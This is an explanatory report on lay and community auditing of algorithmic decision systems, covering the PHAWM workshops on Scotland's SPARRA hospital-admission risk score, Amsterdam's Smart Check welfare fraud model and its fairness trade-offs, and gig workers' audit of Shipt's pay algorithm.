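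## Patients, parents and teachers audit health AI in Scotland

Teachers who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, but patients have much less control over a risk score that their health service calculates about them. The University of Glasgow leads PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a project that develops ways for people without AI expertise to audit systems like this. It began in May 2024 with £3.5 million in funding and involves seven universities. One partner, Public Health Scotland, helped develop the first system that participants examined, so the participants had a more direct route to the system's owner than the students who tried WeAudit.

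### Two systems that make predictions about people

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates how likely someone is to need an emergency stay in hospital within the next year. Scores run from 1 to 99, and a higher score means a higher risk (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024, *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*). SPARRA uses demographic details and records of hospital stays, prescriptions, outpatient appointments and visits to accident and emergency.

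Public Health Scotland updates the scores every month for about 80% of people in Scotland, according to Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM*. GPs can look up a patient's score and may offer closer follow-up to someone at high risk, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024). A patient whose score is too low might not get the follow-up they need.

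The School Attachment Monitor (SAM) is a prototype that aims to help psychologists and psychiatrists identify children whose attachment, or bond, to the adults who look after them is insecure. It uses an established test in which a child hears the start of a story and acts out the rest with dolls. *The School Attachment Monitor* (Rooksby, Di Folco and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for children aged five to nine. A computer presents the stories, a camera films the child and sensors record how the dolls move, so no trained adult has to run the session.

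SPARRA is easier to check than SAM, because hospital records eventually show whether a patient needed emergency care. Responsible AI UK notes that there is no agreed right answer for the SAM recordings. To judge SAM's accuracy, an auditor must first decide whose assessment to compare it with.

### Three workshops on SPARRA

*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three two-hour workshops held between October and December 2024. The researchers advertised through posters, social media and the mailing lists of community organisations, and 96 people volunteered. They chose 12, aged 20 to 74, giving priority to people from marginalised and under-represented groups, and paid them £40 a session. Ten came back for the second workshop and nine for the third.

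In the first workshop, participants discussed when to audit SPARRA, who should do it and what the auditors would need to know. They then filled in a grid showing whom the scores might affect and whether each effect would be good or bad. The facilitators collected the bad effects into a list of possible harms, and groups discussed how to evaluate them. Participants also invented 17 fictional auditors to show the kinds of people who might do the job.

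Most of the auditors they wanted were from outside the organisation that runs the system. They asked for audits before release and at every major change. SPARRA is due for such a change, as a fourth version is to replace the third across Scotland, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*.

By the second workshop, the facilitators had condensed the harms to seven. Participants rated how likely and how serious each one was. The facilitators then explained how measures work in an audit and which ones experts already used to check SPARRA's accuracy and fairness. Participants devised their own measures, first alone and then in groups. Many found this hard, and it took them a long time.

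In the third workshop, groups sketched the screens of an auditing tool. They wanted a ready-made list of harms, definitions and examples of measures, and a simple chart of each result. They also wanted guidance on how well a system must perform to pass.

The researchers kept a lot of control over this process. Participants could rank the harms only after the facilitators had merged them, and the good effects were dropped after the first workshop. GPs, who would use the scores, had not yet taken part, though the researchers planned to involve them later. But the researchers did focus the measuring exercise on the harm that participants ranked highest.

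### Measuring the harm that came top

Most of the ratings were close together, but one harm clearly ranked first: "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses".

Participants assumed that people with few resources leave too little data for SPARRA to work with. Someone who can't take time off work to see a GP, for instance, may have no prescriptions or referrals on record. Their score could then be too low, so the GP might not offer follow-up and an illness could go unnoticed for longer.

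To test for this, participants suggested using income or employment status to identify patients with few resources. Auditors would then compare that group's average score with everyone else's and count equal averages as fair.

Nobody could run this comparison, because SPARRA's data does not include income or employment status. Even with that information, equal average scores would not show that the scores were equally accurate. Suppose auditors followed 1,000 patients in each group for a year and got one of these results:

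| | Average score, few resources | Average score, others | Emergency patients, few resources | Emergency patients, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 10 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Result B | 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |

A score of 10 means a 10% chance of an emergency admission, so about 100 in every 1,000 patients with that score should need one. SPARRA passes the participants' test in result A, even though its scores understate the risk to poorer patients by half. It fails in result B, even though the average score in each group matches that group's actual admission rate. These numbers are invented, but people in deprived parts of Scotland do have a higher risk of emergency admission, so accurate average scores would normally differ between the groups.

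A suitable measure would compare the scores with what later happened to the patients. Auditors could first check, within each group, whether about 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 20 later needed emergency care. They would also have to count the patients SPARRA missed. If GPs followed up only patients who scored above 40, auditors could take everyone who later had an emergency admission and work out what share of each group had scored 40 or less. A much larger share among poorer patients would mean that SPARRA missed them more often.

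Auditors would still need a way to identify patients with few resources. They could use the Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation, a public ranking of small areas. *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services* used this index to divide patients into five groups. Auditors would not have to ask anyone about their pay, but the index describes neighbourhoods, so it would put a poor family in a wealthy area into the wrong group. It may also miss other obstacles to care, such as a job with unpredictable shifts.

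The comparison would leave out the roughly 20% of people without a score, who may well include those who rarely use health services.

GPs' actions also complicate the results. If a high score leads a GP to offer care that keeps someone out of hospital, the score looks too high in hindsight. This matters less for SPARRA than for a tool that warns hospital staff about sepsis, where a doctor may step in within minutes, because many things besides the score affect whether a SPARRA patient has an emergency admission during the year.

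Finally, the participants were worried about late diagnoses, but SPARRA predicts admissions. To test their concern fully, someone would have to link the scores to the dates when doctors diagnosed each illness. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues accept that developers might have to collect more data before an audit like this could continue.

Specialists had already measured something close to the participants' main concern. On 17 December 2024, the day before the workshops ended, Thoma and colleagues published a comparison of SPARRA's error rates across groups. They found that its accuracy varied with deprivation, as well as with age, sex, ethnicity and where people lived, so the participants' worry was realistic. The participants also judged which problem mattered most and why, which can't be determined from error rates alone.

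### Benefits and a third verdict

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops about SPARRA and SAM. The 17 participants included patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). Adults therefore spoke for the children SAM would assess.

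Participants identified effects missing from existing lists of AI risks and harms. This is a good reason to involve them, because an auditor working only from a standard list would probably have missed those effects too. Teachers and parents worried that SAM could stigmatise families and that people would rely on its results without knowing the context, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper. Greater accuracy would not remove either worry, because a school could still damage a family by handling a correct result badly.

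The researchers set out to look for risks and harms, but participants also wanted to record benefits. Anyone deciding whether to keep SPARRA needs to know about both, since a score that misses some patients may still lead to timely help for others.

Participants also felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system, and asked for a third option for impacts that fit neither. For example, a teacher might accept SAM if a psychologist interprets the results but object to a school using it without one. A third verdict would record that view more accurately. But it could also let an organisation avoid dealing with problems if every awkward finding were put in that category, so auditors should have to say what would turn the verdict into a pass.

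Measurement was again the hardest part. Participants found it daunting to work out on their own how to measure an impact, but they responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of measures that other people had used.

PHAWM's written method also covers benefits. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson replace the word "harm" with "event" because they consider "harm" too subjective. An event is anything an AI application triggers that may affect someone. Auditors assess how likely it is, how large its effect would be and whether that effect is good or bad. Judging whether an effect is good or bad is still subjective, because two parents can disagree about whether an early label of insecure attachment would help their child.

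O'Hara and colleagues present the method as a clickable diagram. Auditors first say whether the system makes predictions or generates content, and how much of its workings they can see. The diagram then shows them suitable steps, so a patients' group that can see only a system's results would follow a different path from a health board that can inspect the model.

### The workbench

The project released the PHAWM Workbench, a free online tool, in February 2026. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages:

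1. The "audit instigator", usually an organisation that has built an AI system or may adopt one, describes the system in plain language.
2. The instigator invites people who use the system or whom its decisions affect.
3. Participants identify good and bad impacts, create measures for them and set their own criteria. The system then passes or fails on each participant's criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and decides what to do about them.

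If ten patients audited SPARRA in this way, they could produce ten sets of criteria and ten grades. This keeps concerns that only one person raises from being lost, but the instigator then has to decide whether one well-founded fail outweighs nine passes. The launch announcement mentions only pass and fail, not the third verdict participants had asked for.

Little evidence exists so far of how people use the workbench. One HealthTech's *Building Trustworthy AI* advertised a two-hour session in Edinburgh on 4 June 2026, at which members of the PHAWM team would help people examine an existing AI system. The project is also developing training and support for certification. There appears to be no published case of an organisation that used the workbench and then changed a system because of what participants found, which isn't surprising for a tool less than a year old.

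Di Campli San Vito suggests that participatory auditing could become a selling point, since companies could tell customers that a diverse range of people had vetted their product from the start. This might encourage companies to take part, but it also invites participation-washing. For example, a company could advertise that patients had audited its software without mentioning that half of them failed it. A certificate would be more credible if the company had to publish the participants' verdicts and its response to each.

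### Can lay people audit?

The SPARRA example gives sceptics some support, because the participants' measure would have passed a misleading score and failed an accurate one. If a health board had acted on the measure in result B, the board might have lowered poorer patients' scores until the averages matched, making GPs less likely to help the people the participants wanted to protect.

But auditing involves several skills, and people can be good at one and poor at another. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 laypeople assessed 13 government systems, and their risk ratings broadly agreed with experts' judgments of severity. This is decent evidence that people without training can tell a serious danger from a minor one, although they had some help from first seeing a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring system. Because they judged written scenarios, the study shows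 that they could foresee problems, but not that they could spot them in a system's output.

Agreement with experts is also a limited argument for involving the public, because if laypeople always gave the same ratings, an organisation could save time by asking only the experts. The impacts that lay auditors found that were missing from existing lists are better evidence that they add something.

PHAWM's work on search engines shows how lay auditors can miss a visible fault. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops with 21 people in November and December 2025. Participants used a search engine for Wikipedia articles, which could rank results either by matching the words in a query or by using a neural network that could take account of meaning. For the query "famous doctor", word matching put few relevant articles near the top, while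 the neural network did very well.

Participants described a wide range of effects search rankings could have, including on people's beliefs and on how different groups are represented. The researchers also included a ranking they had deliberately manipulated. By then, participants had come to trust the neural network and examined its results less critically, and they did not notice the manipulations.

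A lack of education is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers recruited on a university campus and the participants included postgraduates, a lecturer and a software engineer. Specialists who saw only the same page of results might also have missed the manipulation, but the workshops did not test this. The students in Park and colleagues' study were similarly ready to trust an AI assistant. The better a system usually performs, the less an audit should rely on people becoming suspicious. A technician who compared the manipulated ranking with the original would have found the difference immediately.

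Participants in the search workshops repeatedly asked to see which documents the engine searched and how it ranked them. This was sensible, since they could check little from the results alone.

Laypeople can also make choices about measurement when they have enough support. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a model that rated credit as good or bad. Each participant worked through the task with a researcher and a prototype tool. They chose which characteristics to protect, such as age or income, matched each one to a measure of fairness, and decided how large a gap between groups they would tolerate.

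The participants considered many characteristics that discrimination law does not cover. They chose measures to suit the context, and some preferred to design their own, whereas experts often apply the same measure to every characteristic. The participants also set stricter limits than experts usually do. One widely accepted standard allows a difference of up to 10% between groups. Luo and colleagues point out that experts, like laypeople, have trouble deciding which characteristics to protect and which measures to use.

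Stricter limits are not always better, because a lender that closes a gap between men and women may widen one between older and younger applicants. Participants' rankings of their choices help show what they would give up, but someone with technical knowledge still has to tell them when their limits conflict.

Choosing a limit is partly a value judgement, so loan applicants have as much right to an opinion on it as statisticians do. But whether comparing averages can detect inaccurate scores is a question of logic that a majority vote cannot settle.

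One sensible way to audit SPARRA would be for patients to say what worries them, a statistician to turn the worry into a measure, and the patients to check that the measure still addresses their concern. The check matters because a statistician may replace the patients' question with one that the available data can answer. If "people who can't easily see a GP" became "people in deprived areas", for example, the audit would overlook a well-paid carer who can never leave the house.

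### Designing the tool and deciding the outcome

Both papers call the participants' work auditing, but the workshops were mainly a way to find out what auditing tools should do. Nobody could run the measure for SPARRA's top-ranked harm, and Public Health Scotland had no published obligation to act on what participants said. Participants helped choose which harm to focus on and influenced the tool's design, so they count as co-creators of those parts, but this gave them no say in whether GPs should keep using SPARRA.

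An audit with the finished workbench would give participants more power. They would choose the impacts and the criteria and reach their own verdicts, whereas in Samiksha's pilot the researchers wrote the criteria that workers applied. But the instigator would still choose the system, invite the participants and decide what to do after the audit. If Public Health Scotland started an audit of SPARRA, it would make all three decisions while being the organisation under audit. Participants could only advise on what to do afterwards, which is placation on Arnstein's ladder.

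A patients' group could start an audit itself, since the tool is free and O'Hara and colleagues intend the method to work outside official audits too. The group could then choose whom to invite and publish the results without anyone's permission. However, the detailed SPARRA data is not public, so without help from Public Health Scotland the group could describe how scores might fail poorer patients but not find out how often they do.

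Public Health Scotland could solve much of this problem by letting an independent statistician apply the patients' measures to the confidential records and by promising to reply publicly to the results by a fixed date. Patients would still not control SPARRA, but officials would find it harder to ignore their conclusions.

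## Welfare recipients and Amsterdam's fraud-detection model

PHAWM's researchers asked patients how to audit SPARRA, but not whether Scotland should have it. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients and their advocates raised that question themselves in March 2022, when they asked the city to abandon Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city carried on for another twenty months, then stopped because the model had failed the city's own tests.

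The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its documents and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing records on individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, but outsiders rarely get even this much access. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds few independent evaluations of the AI systems that governments use in welfare and employment.

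### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, another national system for finding possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

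In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, concedes that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

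The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. According to one document, the model was predicted to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a prediction, and left out gender and nationality. A flag did not mean rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate and a third would decide on the application.

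The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. The city admitted that deciding which of these cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. The cases were also unusual in that more than half carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries.

### The council asks the city to stop

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other people from outside government.

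City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to the council's feedback, they reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But council members still objected to the project as a whole, and after six months they stopped taking part. In its letter of March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

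Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have agreed to any design. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that members were afraid of another scandal. He may be right, since Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who has campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, says they distrusted the project from the start. But people can be emotional about a plan and still have sound reasons to oppose it, and de Koning joined the team after the council had withdrawn.

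Other advocates had similar worries. Henk Kroon, who helps people on benefits at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that an algorithm would make mistakes harder to correct because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls". Applicants may find it harder to dispute a score than a caseworker's misreading of a bank statement.

### Testing the first model

The city went ahead and tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022 the analysts found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

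The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers tended to make the opposite mistakes to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, so the city was choosing between two biased processes.

Whether a process is biased, and against whom, also depends on how the tester counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

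| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the group's flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

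The false positive share is the share of a group that the model flags multiplied by the false discovery rate, which is the share of those flags that are wrong. For Dutch applicants this is 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.7%, and for non-Dutch applicants 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.7%. The false positive share shows a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the false discovery rate shows one against Dutch applicants. The two measures disagree because flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be justified, but the model flagged so much more of that group that a larger share of it was wrongly flagged.

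The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice was defensible and gave priority to reducing harm to applicants.

The false positive share divides the number of wrong flags by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides it only by the people whose applications did not need investigating. Lighthouse sometimes writes "rate" where it means "share". Its figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants did not need investigating, and the model flagged 137 of them. Among every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, about 403 did not need investigating, and the model flagged 177 of them. The non-Dutch group's false positive share was therefore 1.3 times the Dutch group's,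 but its false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

An applicant who has filled in the form correctly might well care more about the rate. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, and nothing else about the two groups had changed, the model would have met the city's standard. It would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

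The table is more useful for comparing the measures, because it can't show how many ordinary applicants would have faced a needless investigation. Its figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications warranted investigation, far more than caseworkers normally flagged, and Lighthouse does not specify which dataset the figures come from.

### When fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse overstates a mathematical result in arguing that when groups really do differ in how often they need investigating, reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved the narrower result for tools that predict reoffending, and *Scaling the Queue* (2026) notes that it applies to any classification in which the groups have different base rates. Here, a group's base rate is the share of its applications that deserve investigation.

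If base rates differ between groups, and some of the model's flags are right and some wrong, the groups cannot have equal false discovery rates, false positive rates and miss rates (the share of applications deserving investigation that the model fails to flag) at once. Two of the three can still match, and a better model can narrow several of the gaps between groups together.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 Dutch applications and 400 of 1,000 non-Dutch ones deserve investigation. The model flags 200 in each group, 50 of them wrongly. The groups then have the same false discovery rate (25%) and the same false positive share (5%), so the city's measure and the one it rejected can both be equal across groups. But the false positive rate is 50 out of 700 for Dutch applicants (7.1%) and 50 out of 600 for non-Dutch applicants (8.3%). The model also misses half of the Dutch applications that deserve investigation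 and 62.5% of the non-Dutch ones.

The model in that example flags equal numbers from each group, but Smart Check did not. If Smart Check had kept flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants while their false positive share fell to 13.7%, about 26% of those flags would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. The gap in the false discovery rate would have grown from 6 percentage points to 14.

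The base rates may be unreliable because they come from investigators' judgements. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with one group, they would have created part of the difference between the groups. Sennay Ghebreab, whose lab at the University of Amsterdam the city consulted, gave a similar warning about training on past cases.

Mathematics can show the trade-offs of each choice, but it can't determine which ones to accept. An official responsible for the investigators' time might prefer equal false discovery rates, while a migrant with a correct application might prefer equal false positive rates. The city made this choice itself. Before the first results came in, the council had asked for the project to end, so it had no part in judging them.

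### Changing the weights

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among cases that had deserved investigation. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and problem applications, so the model was less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

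This worked on the city's chosen measure. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, reweighting substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. A bias test covers only the groups someone thinks to include, and a benefit recipient with children might well have suggested checking parents.

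Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model can treat migrants and women each fairly on average, yet still discriminate against migrant women. If the city corrected that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Bias also becomes harder to detect as the groups get smaller.

### The pilot and its cancellation

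Amsterdam's elected city council learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

The pilot ran from April to July of that year according to the city's register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than the old process but flagged more, and it was hardly any better at finding the applications that deserved attention.

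The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

The reversal is hard to interpret because it could be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, the difference would be 22%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The same percentage gap with more wrong flags would be less likely to be due to chance. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have settled the question but would have exposed more applicants to wrong flags.

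The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. It had been trained on cases in which more than half deserved investigation. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry now lists the model as out of use. The rest of the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate, a claim the pilot's results did not support.

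After the decision, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the council always said so.

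### The question outside the bias tests

The city and the council judged Smart Check's proportionality by different standards. In its register entry, the city calls the model proportionate because a model more accurate than caseworkers would mean fewer needless investigations. The council weighed the model against the size of the problem, and thought that fraud in 3% of applications did not justify having an algorithm score every applicant.

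A bias test can't show which of these views is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some people understand algorithmic fairness as a comparison between people or groups. A model passes that kind of test whether it wrongly flags 10% of every group or 1%. Equal treatment doesn't settle how many needless investigations a city may impose, or whether it should profile applicants at all.

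The council's 3% figure gives its argument some support. When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. If a tool catches 24 of the 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 970, it produces 97 false alarms and 24 correct flags. But caseworkers face the same difficulty, and Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so the share of applications it was meant to find was higher than 3%. Assessing the council's argument also requires a judgement about how much intrusion is acceptable to prevent a given amount of fraud and debt.

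Smart Check failed by the city's criteria, which were bias and effectiveness, though the city might have fixed it with a higher threshold and another year of work. Van der Vliet says the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot, and the results support that fear. They don't show that the project was disproportionate, and the council's objection on that ground would have been just as strong if the model had passed.

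### Could 15 people speak for 35,000?

About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were receiving welfare at the end of 2024. The council had 15 members, not all of them recipients. Its views can't be treated as a poll of recipients, because the members were not a random sample and people who join a committee on welfare policy probably have stronger views on it than most recipients do.

Smart Check screened applicants, but the council was better placed to speak for people already on benefits. Some applicants were new to the system, and the city would turn others down. Applicants with simple, correct forms might have welcomed a model that promised fewer investigations, as might Dutch women, whom caseworkers were more likely to flag wrongly. Neither the city's published description nor the Pulitzer Center account explains how council members were chosen or whether they consulted other recipients.

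But the council could be useful without being a representative sample of welfare recipients. Its members knew how an investigation affects someone waiting for money to pay the rent, and they had worked on welfare policy long enough to compare this plan with earlier ones. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, a page on the city's research platform, describes the same trade-off, in which a panel explores an issue in depth with one group instead of reaching a broad public. A survey of randomly chosen applicants that explained the alternatives could have shown how widely others shared the council's view.

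The council's case also rested partly on applicants' rights, which scoring them in this way could violate even if most of them didn't mind. A committee of 15 can make that argument as well as one of 1,000, though it cannot settle whether the argument is correct.

### A say without a veto

The council influenced which features the model used, which is more than most participants get to do, but the city could have rejected that advice too. The city also chose the fairness measure, ran the tests, judged the results and decided when to stop. Council members were therefore influential advisers on the design, which amounts to placation on Arnstein's ladder, but they were not co-creators of the evaluation under the strict definition.

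The city describes their role more generously. *Citizen panel* reports that the council gave "valuable input" and that the algorithm "was eventually discontinued", but not that the council had asked for this in 2022. A reader could easily conclude that the city had taken its advice. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* also presents Smart Check as an example of participation and leaves out that request. The consultation did change the model, but describing it this way comes close to participation-washing.

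The city's own rules, Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, describe a better practice. They tell officials to be clear from the start about the scope of participation and to explain their choices honestly, including decisions that go against what citizens have said. An honest description of Smart Check would say that the council could suggest changes but not end the project, and that it asked the city to end it anyway. It would also explain why the city refused. In *Inspraak mag geen vinkje zijn!* (roughly, "Having a say must not be a box to tick"), the National Ombudsman's investigators made a similar point about Dutch welfare policy in general (Jonquière, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023).

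The case for giving the council a veto is that the people who would bear the harm had the strongest reason to examine the plan closely, and without the power to refuse they could only help improve something they did not want. But a veto would have let a small, unelected group block a policy that other residents pay for and that might have spared some applicants an investigation. A veto would also have left the caseworkers' bias in place, as the cancellation did.

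It would have been better if the elected city council had considered the council's objection before anyone built the model. Councillors answer to all residents, including welfare recipients, and voters elect them to make decisions such as how to weigh fraud prevention against privacy. They could also have chosen the fairness measure. The city's own reading list on participation includes an article by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argues that such choices are political and call for public deliberation. Councillors could still have approved Smart Check, but they would have had to explain publicly why they disagreed with the people it would score.

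In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and asked public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). A national ban would protect recipients regardless of local politics, but it would also rule out even a model that treated people more fairly than caseworkers do.

Even a veto would only have let the council reject Smart Check. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the paperwork that recipients must submit whenever their circumstances change, and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The council might have suggested something similar, but the city had worked on Smart Check for about two years before it first presented the plan to council members.

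## Gig workers who audit the algorithms that pay them

Some gig workers have tested, without the company's help or permission, the algorithms that set their pay, whereas Amsterdam's welfare recipients had to rely on the city to test Smart Check. The gig workers wanted their own evidence to bargain with, as did the Nordic unions that studied workplace computers in the 1970s.

### Shipt's new pay formula

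Shipt is an American grocery delivery firm that the retailer Target bought in 2017. It used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In early 2020 it began moving them to a new pay algorithm, which workers called V2. Shipt said V2 rewarded effort, such as driving time and the number of products, but the company kept the formula secret.

Many workers thought their pay had fallen. Willy Solis, who worked for Shipt in Texas, organised colleagues through Facebook, according to the advocacy group NELP. Workers sent screenshots of their pay histories to organisers, who typed each order into a spreadsheet. This took many hours, so in the summer of 2020 the organisers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers' campaigns, began working with Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT.

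In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the Shipt Calculator, a tool they built. Workers texted screenshots to a phone number, and software read the orders from the images. Workers could then text a command to find out their average pay and what they would have earned under the old formula. The researchers had also offered to build a website, but the organisers preferred texting because many platform workers have no desktop computer.

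Because the old formula was public, the researchers could work out what it would have paid for any order. For one order of $187.55 in groceries, it would have paid $5 plus $14.07, or $19.07. Shipt paid the worker $14.00, which was $5.07 less.

The researchers treated any order whose pay differed from the old formula as a V2 order, so a misread digit could look like a pay cut. The software sometimes misread a $16 order as $6. To limit these errors, the researchers dropped orders whose base pay and tip did not add up to the recorded total.

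By October 2020, 201 workers had sent in 5,684 orders. After removing doubtful records and workers with fewer than ten orders, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 people. On average, V2 paid slightly more than the old formula would have, but 41% of the workers earned less. Half of those lost at least 10% per order.

Coworker.org (2020) published early results in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* two days before Shipt workers began a three-day stoppage. Shipt said that average base pay had stayed about the same. Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* pointed out that the audit's findings were consistent with this. The average could stay about the same even if a large minority of workers took a pay cut. The strikers' main demand was a return to the old formula, but Calacci and Pentland do not report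 that Shipt agreed.

The same people tended to lose week after week. Coworker.org found this suspicious because, if V2 were simply bad at estimating effort, the errors should have been spread evenly across workers. But the old formula rewarded expensive orders, so someone who mostly delivered a few costly items to nearby homes would lose under almost any formula based on effort. The researchers could not test this more innocent explanation because the screenshots did not show distances or numbers of items.

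### Uber's share of the fare

Calacci later worked with a larger team on FairFare, a tool for measuring a ride-hailing company's "take rate", the percentage of each fare that it keeps. This time the researchers made the first approach (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, *FairFare*, 2025). After winning a grant for community-led audits, they contacted a drivers' union in Colorado in June 2023. The union had just failed to get a transparency bill through the state legislature. Some organisers thought lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

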